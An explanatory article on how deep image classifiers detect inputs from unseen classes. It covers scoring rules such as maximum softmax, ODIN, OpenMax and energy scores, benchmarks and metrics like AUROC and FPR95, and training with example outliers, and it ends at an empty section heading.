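# How deep classifiers reject inputs from unseen classes, and why they still confuse them with known ones

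## What it means to reject an unseen class

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. For an image classifier, these are usually pictures of things that belong to none of the classes it learned. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may even do so with confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. An OOD detector also decides whether the input belongs to any known class. If it rejects the input, the system can pass it to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands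 control back to the driver when it encounters a scene unlike anything in its training.

### From an image to a decision

A deep classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the image into a vector of numbers, the features, and a final layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With a logit a for cat and b for dog,

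p(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

and p(dog) is the remainder. The two always sum to 1, so nothing remains for "neither", and one of the animals gets at least 0.5 whatever the picture shows. With K classes the floor for the top class is 1/K.

In practice the top probability is often far above that floor. Softmax depends only on the difference between logits, so logits of 10 and 7 give cat a probability of 0.95, and so do 1 and −2, though the second pair may reflect much weaker evidence for either animal. The exponential also turns small differences in logits into large differences in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

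One might add an extra output for "other" and train it on assorted pictures. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, object that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. The usual remedy leaves the classes alone and computes a score S(x) for each input x, where a higher score means "more likely a known class". A threshold τ turns the score into a decision:

accept x if S(x) ≥ τ, and reject it otherwise.

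An accepted input keeps the classifier's label. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. With the threshold τ at 0.9, the cat-dog system would reject an airplane that scores 0.6 but accept one that scores 0.95. It would also reject a dog photographed at an odd angle that scores 0.7. Accepting an unseen class and rejecting a known one are both forms of ID-OOD confusion, where ID stands for in-distribution and OOD for out-of-distribution. Moving the threshold makes one of these mistakes less common and the other more common.

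### Which inputs a detector should reject

New inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift changes which classes appear, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown airplanes. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not their classes, as when a new camera blurs the pictures. The usual view is that a detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog, because it still shows a dog. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that a human annotator would not call such a picture novel, and that rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to handle it. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want to reject everything that strays from the training distribution, whatever its class.

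The formal definitions differ slightly. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels that also changes the distribution of images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, hold the distribution of images fixed and let only the distribution of labels given an image change. The first definition fits unseen classes better, because adding airplanes to a stream of cat and dog pictures changes the distribution of images.

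Unseen classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and an airplane far-OOD. Researchers define these terms differently, so the same pair of datasets can be near-OOD under one definition and far-OOD under another. The first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) classed datasets with only a semantic shift as near-OOD and those that also look obviously different as far-OOD. It counted FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, as near-OOD for the handwritten digits of MNIST because the backgrounds look alike. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead graded pairs by the average probability that an ensemble of classifiers assigns to each known class on the OOD images. For digits and clothing, that probability was below one in a thousand, which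 made the pair far-OOD.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection both aim to classify the known classes and reject the rest, and they differ mainly in how researchers test them. In open-set recognition, a model trains on K of the N classes in a dataset and is then tested on all N, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. OOD detection studies more often take the unseen classes from a separate dataset. According to Yang and colleagues, open-set researchers also tend to avoid extra training data, while OOD researchers often use it.

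Anomaly detection differs more because it treats the normal data as a single group and doesn't need to tell its classes apart. Salehi and colleagues note that its training data may already contain some anomalies. An anomaly can also be a rare member of the training distribution. For example, a hairless cat is unusual among cats, but a system that classifies cats and dogs should still accept it.

### Open space risk

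The open-set literature supplies a way to express what goes wrong when a classifier accepts too much. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, considered a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. Everything on the dog side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, and so a raccoon that lands there becomes a dog too. They called the region far from the training data open space, and defined the open space risk of a classifier as

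R = (volume of open space it accepts) / (volume of all the space it accepts),

with both volumes taken inside a large ball. If the accepted region has a volume of 10, and 8 of that lies far from any training example, the risk is 0.8. When there are several known classes, as in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024), the accepted space is the region that the classifier would assign to any of them.

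A detector could push this risk close to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training images, but it would then reject most new cats and dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the open space risk and a weighted error on the training data. Their definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space. Bendale and Boult argue for feature space over pixel space, because an image can be very close to a training image in pixel space and still receive a confident wrong label.

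*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) notes that the risk is hard to quantify because the unseen classes are by definition unavailable during training. Researchers mostly compare detectors by other measures, computed on test sets of known and unseen classes.

### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. Suppose three pictures of cats and dogs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two pictures of airplanes score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair an animal with an airplane, and the animal scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC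 of 1, while random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector can do well even with scores that would be absurd as probabilities. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, noise received an average score of 91%, but the detector still achieved an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits scored higher.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold τ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used this measure, and *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) defines it the same way. Measuring FPR95 requires OOD inputs, but setting the threshold requires only known ones, since one can sort the scores of held-out cats and dogs and cut off the lowest 5%.

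A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a very poor FPR95. If it scores 90% of ID inputs above every OOD input and the other 10% below every OOD input, its AUROC is 0.9. But to accept 95% of ID inputs, it needs a threshold so low that it also accepts every OOD input, so its FPR95 is 100%.

Neither measure accounts for how often unseen classes appear. If a detector with an FPR95 of 60% receives 900 known and 100 unseen inputs, then at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, it rejects about 45 known inputs and 40 unseen ones, so more than half of the inputs it rejects are from known classes.

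| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 known inputs | 855 | 45 |
| 100 unseen inputs | 60 | 40 |

Of the detector's 85 rejections, 45 are mistakes. Among the 915 accepted inputs, 60 belong to no known class. If the stream held 500 known and 500 unseen inputs, the same detector at the same threshold would reject 25 known inputs and 200 unseen ones, so only one rejection in nine would be wrong. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUROC, changes with the mix of inputs. Anyone who reviews rejected inputs by hand will care about that mix at least as much as about the AUROC.

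Published FPR95 figures do not all measure the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unseen ones. Converting between this and the version that treats known inputs as positive requires the full ROC curve. Swapping the positive class does not change AUROC, provided the sign of the score is also reversed.

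### The standard test sets

Most comparisons of detectors rely on a few public image collections. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs each set of known classes with fixed near- and far-OOD sets. Recent work still uses this framework, including *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026).

| Known classes (ID) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
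|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, of which the benchmark sets aside 1,000 for tuning. Zhang and colleagues divided the OOD sets for CIFAR into near and far by content. The near-OOD sets show distinct objects, as CIFAR does, while the far-OOD sets show digits (MNIST and SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) or whole scenes (Places365). The benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they contain CIFAR classes.

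ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. The benchmark uses 45,000 of the ImageNet-1K validation images for testing and 5,000 for tuning. Its OOD sets include SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories in ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. ImageNet-200 uses 200 of the 1,000 classes and the same OOD sets, for researchers with less computing power.

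Because ImageNet has so many known classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which unseen classes are close to them in meaning. They instead sorted the ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how badly existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how they grouped the sets. The same finding is more informative on CIFAR.

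The OOD images that the benchmark provides for tuning and the outliers it provides for training share no classes with its OOD test images. The training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes for the two CIFAR benchmarks and from the remaining 800 ImageNet-1K classes for ImageNet-200. The benchmark provides none for ImageNet-1K, where outliers that do not overlap with the test sets are hard to find. A "full-spectrum" variant of the two ImageNet benchmarks adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes, which the detector should accept.

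### The main families of detectors

Wang and colleagues divide detectors into scoring rules (also called post-hoc detectors), which work on an already trained network, and methods that change the training.

Output-based detectors compute the score from the logits or softmax probabilities, so they measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label fits. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on example outliers, in the hope that it will also be uncertain on classes not among those examples. Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, or from a prototype, a point that represents a whole class. Metric learning trains the network so that distances between features reflect whether two inputs share a class, which should make these distances more informative. Meta-learning trains a detector on many small simulated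 tasks, called episodes, each with its own known and unseen classes, so that it can adapt to a new set of known classes from a few examples of each.

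## Rejection from the classifier's own outputs

Most output-based scores require very little extra computation, because the classifier already computes the K logits z₁, …, z_K. Researchers usually proposed a new score to fix a particular fault in an older one.

### Maximum softmax probability

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed is the largest softmax probability,

S(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

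In one set of experiments, the highest class probability separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and a CIFAR-100 classifier's with an AUROC of 0.91. The same score also separated the images that the two classifiers labelled correctly from those they got wrong, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.87. This second result suggests a weakness, because an ambiguous image of a known class can get as low a top probability as an image of an unseen class.

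The baseline did worse when the unseen inputs resembled the known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and got an AUROC of 0.75 when they tested it against five others. They also trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text. Its score separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

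### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to the softmax score. First, it divides the logits by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max_k exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

With T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax score. ODIN often uses a T as high as 1000, which pushes every probability towards 1/K but also changes how the images rank.

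Suppose a classifier knows dogs, cats, cars and trucks. A picture of a dog gets logits (10, 9, 0, 0), because dogs look like cats, and a picture from an unseen class gets (5, 2, 2, 2). At T = 1 the dog scores 0.73 and the unseen image 0.87, so the detector ranks them the wrong way round. At T = 1000 the dog scores 0.2513 and the unseen image 0.2506, which is the right order. When T is large,

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_j (z_max − z_j)),

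so the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 7 for the dog and 3 for the unseen image. At T = 1 the exponential gives most of the weight to the closest rival, and the cat logit drags the dog's score down. The ODIN experiments found the same pattern in real images: the logits below the top one were more spread out for known classes than for unseen ones.

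The second change alters the image itself. ODIN moves each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score,

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)),

where the gradient ∇ measures how the score responds to each pixel. It then runs the altered image through the network and uses the new score. Every image gains from this, but those with larger gradients gain more. To first order, log S rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Images from known classes tended to have larger gradients, so the step widened the difference between known and unseen.

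In the original experiments, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet. But T and ε were chosen separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset, which a deployed system would not have. According to an appendix, the choice of tuning images mattered little, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD images.

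ODIN helped much less in a harder test, where 80 classes of CIFAR-100 served as known and the other 20 as unseen. It lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The known and unseen images came from the same collection, so they differed little except in their classes.

### OpenMax

OpenMax slightly predates the softmax baseline and takes a different approach. Bendale and Boult observed that a softmax threshold does not keep the accepted region near the training data. Raising the top logit always raises its probability, however unusual the other logits are, so open space risk, in the previous section's terms, is unbounded.

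"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proposed comparing the whole vector of logits with the usual pattern for the predicted class. A picture of a hammerhead shark normally produces high logits for other sharks and large fish as well as for hammerheads, and low ones for baseballs. An image optimised to fool the network into answering "hammerhead" may have the high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern.

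OpenMax works in four steps:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used 20). The fitted cumulative distribution F_k(d) estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for class k.
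3. For a new image, take the α highest logits (they used α = 10) and multiply the i-th highest by w_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i), where F_i and d_i belong to that logit's class.
4. Add up everything that step 3 removed, make the total the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and apply softmax to all K + 1 logits.

The system rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low. (The algorithm as printed has exp(−…) in step 3 where the accompanying text calls for the cumulative distribution, 1 − exp(−…). The printed version would treat inputs close to the class average as the most suspicious, so the steps above follow the text.)

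Suppose an image has logits (10, 5, 5) and, for simplicity, OpenMax adjusts only the first. If the image lies so far from the class average that F = 1, the weight is 0.1. The top logit falls to 1, and the 9 removed from it becomes the logit for "unknown", which gets a probability of 0.96. If F = 0.5, the logits become (5.5, 5, 5), with 4.5 for "unknown". The highest probability is then 0.39, down from 0.987 before the adjustment, so a threshold on uncertainty could still reject the image.

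Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, with 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unseen classes and 15,000 fooling images. At the best threshold for each method, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did. Part of this advantage comes from the fooling images, which are a different problem from ordinary photographs of unseen classes.

Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax bounds the open space risk, measured in the space of logits. But an image of an unseen class can still land near the average of a known one. A shark of an unfamiliar species may produce nearly the same logits as one of a familiar species, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject such close variants. In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) kept the Weibull calibration but dropped the class averages and the distances to them, and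 reported better results than OpenMax.

### Maximum logit

A classifier with a thousand classes has many that look alike. If an image shows a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds, the logits might be 10 for each and far lower for everything else. Neither breed can then have a probability above 0.5, so a softmax threshold may reject the image even though it plainly shows a known kind of animal. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit directly:

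S(x) = max_k z_k.

The dog now scores 10, whether or not the second breed also fits.

On CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap little, the change raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. With the 365 scene categories of Places365 as the known classes, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but much of that gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 on photographs of 69 unseen scene categories.

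The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give an image several labels. Softmax raises one label's probability only by lowering others, which makes little sense if an image contains both a dog and a car. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying softmax to such a classifier lowered AUROC by 19.6 percentage points on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many objects.

### The energy score

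The maximum logit ignores all the other logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that includes them:

S(x) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

They define energy as the negative of this score, so a low energy means a high score. With T = 1, the value they recommend, the score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. It is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the others.

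The difference from softmax shows up when one takes logarithms. At T = 1,

log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score.

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known classes, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference that a detector could use. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images run through a CIFAR-10 classifier. The top probabilities were nearly the same, 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number from SVHN, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

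Across six OOD datasets, the energy score lowered that classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. The energy score therefore helped mostly near the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, and improved the overall ordering less.

A high temperature helped ODIN but made the energy score worse. This is because, as T grows, the energy score approaches the average logit plus a constant, whereas ODIN's score comes to depend on the gap between the top logit and the average. If known and unseen images have similar average logits, only ODIN's score separates them.

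Liu and colleagues also argued that the energy score reflects how probable the input is under the training distribution. The logarithm of a probability density p(x) proportional to Σ_k exp(z_k) equals the energy score minus a constant that is the same for every input. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that a detector can ignore this constant. But ordinary training does not guarantee that this p(x) matches the real distribution of images. The usual loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 4 to every logit of a training image raises its energy score by 4 without changing its loss.

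Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the correct label's logit, which makes up most of the energy score, so training images should tend to get high scores, though this isn't guaranteed. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) gives conditions under which an energy-like score exactly tracks the log density of the features. All feature vectors must have length 1, those of each class must follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around a central direction, with the same spread for every class, and the classes must be equally common. A standard classifier does not meet these conditions, so its energy score is better treated as a useful heuristic.

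### When magnitude helps and when it misleads

The following table compares four scores on three invented sets of logits. The last column is the average gap between the top logit and the others.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score (T = 1) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | 10 | 10.01 | 5 |
| (6, 1, 1) | 0.987 | 6 | 6.01 | 5 |
| (10, 9, 9) | 0.576 | 10 | 10.55 | 1 |

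The first two rows differ only by a constant, 4, which softmax cancels. If the first image shows a known class and the second an unseen one, no threshold on the softmax probability can separate them at any temperature. A threshold of 8 on the maximum logit or the energy score does separate them.

There is some reason to expect real images to behave this way. The final layer computes the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants, so longer feature vectors tend to give larger logits. Wang and colleagues found that images of known classes had longer feature vectors than those of unseen classes, both on CIFAR-10 and on bird photographs. They suggest this is why the maximum logit and the energy score did well in their tests. In the cat-dog classifier, a picture of an airplane may contain few of the patterns the network has learned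 to respond to.

Suppose instead that the second row is a known dog in poor light and the third is a fox. The fox shares strong features with several known animals, so its logits are all high. Softmax ranks the two images correctly, at 0.987 for the dog and 0.576 for the fox. The maximum logit ranks the fox above the dog, and the energy score makes the error slightly larger because resemblance to any known class raises the score. Magnitude measures how much evidence the network finds for its known classes, which can be high for an unseen class that resembles them.

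Burapacheep and Li's ImageNet results fit this account. On far-OOD images, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 38%, against 51% for softmax. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, the energy score did slightly worse, at 61% against 57%.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at the logits below the top one. They used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Unseen images had lower top logits than known images, but their other logits were higher. Liang and colleagues therefore score an image by the average gap,

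S(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_j (z_max − z_j).

This score, which they call LogitGap, also determines ODIN's softmax score at high temperature. It ranks the dog above the fox, but it cannot separate the first two rows of the table, because a constant added to every logit cancels out of the gap, as it does in softmax. Liang and colleagues also found that the lowest logits mostly add noise, so a refined version averages over only the highest ones.

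How the network was trained also affects how informative magnitude is. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Several of the training methods improve accuracy by blending or splicing training images. They also squeezed the maximum logits into a narrower range, so the logits for known and unseen classes overlapped more. Retraining a classifier to be more accurate can therefore make a detector that relies on magnitude worse.

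### Changing the activations before scoring

ReAct, ASH and SCALE alter the activations, the individual numbers in the feature vector, before computing the logits. They then usually apply the energy score to those logits. They don't change the network's weights, and the system can still predict the label from the original features.

ReAct puts a ceiling c on every activation:

h′_i = min(h_i, c).

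Unseen inputs sometimes produce a few abnormally large activations, which can be enough to create a high logit. Capping each activation at a ceiling c is meant to limit this effect. For example, an activation of 20 with a weight of 0.5 adds 10 to a logit, but only 2 if c is 4. If most activations from known images lie below c, the cap has little effect on those images.

ASH removes the small activations. It sets every activation below a chosen percentile of the image's own feature vector to zero, which can mean most of them. One version then multiplies the remaining activations by

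r = exp(sum of all activations / sum of those kept).

SCALE computes the same factor as ASH but multiplies the whole feature vector by it, without removing any activations. Suppose the activations are (4, 3, 2, 1) and ASH keeps the top half. All four sum to 10 and the top two sum to 7, so the factor is exp(10/7), or about 4.2. ASH gives roughly (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0), while SCALE gives (16.7, 12.5, 8.3, 4.2).

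The factor depends on how evenly the activations are spread. An image with activations (7, 2, 1, 0) has the same total, but its top half sums to 9, so its factor is only about 3.0. SCALE therefore increases the energy score more for images whose activations are spread over many features. This helps only if known images have more evenly spread activations than unseen ones, which may not hold for every trained network.

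Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct and SCALE were among the detectors whose results dropped most clearly on classifiers with above-standard accuracy. The training methods that narrowed the maximum logits also compressed the features and left more of them near zero, so the activations no longer had the distribution that these detectors exploit. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) observe in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many detectors also lose performance when moved from one architecture to another. They report that their own method, which rescales the logits, works well across a variety of architectures without access to the training data.

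### Overconfidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks makes confident predictions, rather than uncertain ones, on inputs that look nothing like the training data.

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, or from the closely related leaky ReLU. The layers may be fully connected, convolutional or residual, with average or max pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The theorem assumes that within a region no two classes have the same linear part. They think an ordinary trained network would hardly ever violate this condition.

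Under this assumption, multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α makes the probability of one of the classes approach 1.

The proof follows the straight line from the origin through x. Each region is convex, so the line can enter and leave it only once. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

z_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k,

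where the slope s_k and the constant a_k do not depend on α. Because the linear parts differ, two classes can tie for the largest slope only for an exceptional set of directions with zero volume. Otherwise one class has the largest slope, and its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α.

Suppose the cat logit is 0.3α + 1 and the dog logit is 0.2α + 3. The dog leads by 1 at α = 10, but the cat leads by 8 at α = 100, which gives it a probability of 0.9997. Raising the temperature divides the lead by a constant, so a large enough α still brings the cat's probability close to 1.

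Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. Their proof covers softmax confidence, but scores that keep the logits' magnitude behave differently. The maximum logit and the energy score grow without limit if the largest slope is positive, so the detector accepts the input. If all the slopes are negative, both scores fall without limit even as the top softmax probability approaches 1. For example, with logits of −0.2α and −0.3α, at α = 100 the top probability is above 0.9999, but the maximum logit is −20, which is below any sensible threshold for acceptance.

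The theorem also has limited direct application to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and multiplying an image by a large α takes it outside that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an experiment they scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. So extreme confidence is possible within the valid range, at least for harsh noise patterns. But a photograph of a fox may lie close to pictures of dogs, and a theorem about what happens infinitely far away does not explain why a classifier accepts it. The theorem also does not cover networks with attention layers or smooth activation functions, since their logits are not piecewise linear.

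Some classifiers have low confidence on inputs far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), one for each training example x_i, where γ sets how fast the terms shrink with distance. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and left open how to give ordinary neural networks the same property.

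CEDA and ACET are two changes to training, proposed as interim measures. CEDA adds noise images to each batch and penalises the network for any confidence it has in them. These images are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, and all are then blurred. ACET searches near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, and penalises the network's confidence in that version instead.

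For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability changed as follows:

| Unseen inputs | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

Neither method increased the classifier's error on CIFAR-10. ACET delayed the effect that the theorem describes but did not remove it. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Both methods also helped with the house numbers in SVHN, which neither had used in training. They did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. Noise may be too unlike real objects to teach a network where its known classes end. An alternative is to penalise confidence on real photographs of other things.

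## Training the classifier with example outliers

CEDA trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about noise, which did not help it reject the photographs in CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure uses real images of other things instead of noise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) provide a collection of 300,000 such images in *outlier exposure*, the method's code repository. They took it from a much larger set, 80 Million Tiny Images, and removed images from the classes in CIFAR and in two scene datasets often used as test outliers, Places and LSUN.

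### The outlier exposure loss

The training loss has one term for ID images x with labels y, and one for outliers x′:

L = mean[−log p_y(x)] + α · mean[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the correct label's probability rises. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction, and it is smallest when all K classes get a probability of 1/K. The weight α balances the two.

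Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives a training picture of an airplane a cat probability of 0.95. The second term is then −½(log 0.95 + log 0.05), or about 1.52. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. Its gradient with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, so training lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit until they are equal. Logits of (10, 10) and (0, 0) both give this minimum.

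The trained network still has K outputs, and the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

### An extra class for outliers

The second design adds output K + 1 for "none of these" and trains it with the outliers as its examples. The score is then

S(x) = 1 − p_{K+1}(x).

Adding a class for outliers removes an ambiguity in outlier exposure. A cat-and-dog classifier trained with outlier exposure may give a dog that looks like a cat probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the same output it is trained to give for an airplane. With the extra class, it can give the dog (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the airplane (0.02, 0.02, 0.96).

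The new output works only for images that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples for the extra class. When tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, the network recognised bottles and cans as outliers but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes. Using only two outlier classes makes the test severe, and a broader set should cover more. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples share some structure and represent the inputs the system will receive, but they consider this unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, where the unexpected inputs differ each time.

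*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, raises the same objection. It treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on what a detector can achieve when its designer already has labelled examples of the unseen inputs. It also reports that adding an output to an already fine-tuned network disrupted the learned features, so the extra-class model had to start again from general ImageNet weights. Outlier exposure adds no output, so it can fine-tune the existing classifier.

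### One-versus-all classifiers

A one-versus-all classifier can reject an image without any training outliers. It replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class,

σ(z_k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)),

and these need not sum to 1. For a training image with label y, the loss is

−log σ(z_y) − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − σ(z_k)).

Each output thus learns to be high for its own class and low for all the others. If an airplane image gets a cat logit of −3 and a dog logit of −4, softmax still assigns cat a probability of 0.73, but the separate sigmoid probabilities are 0.05 for cat and 0.02 for dog.

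Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, show how to combine the K outputs into K + 1 probabilities that do sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(z_j)), and p_unknown = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(z_j)).

For the airplane, "unknown" gets 0.94. The formula is a softmax with an extra logit fixed at zero, so p_unknown always falls as the energy score at T = 1 rises, and the two rank images identically. The difference is in the training. Adding 4 to every logit leaves the softmax loss unchanged, as the previous section explained, but it changes the one-versus-all loss, so training now constrains the absolute level of the logits.

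However, that meaning comes only from the known classes. In the cat-dog classifier, dogs are the cat output's only negative examples, and nothing in the loss makes that output low for airplanes. A classifier with a thousand classes has far more varied negatives. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one-versus-all training alone did not improve AUROC. Their version ties each output to a prototype, so that the output is high only in a limited region of feature space. It also adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss to preserve accuracy on the known classes. If outliers are available, a one-versus-all classifier can also use them as negative examples for every class.

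### Small benchmarks and large ones

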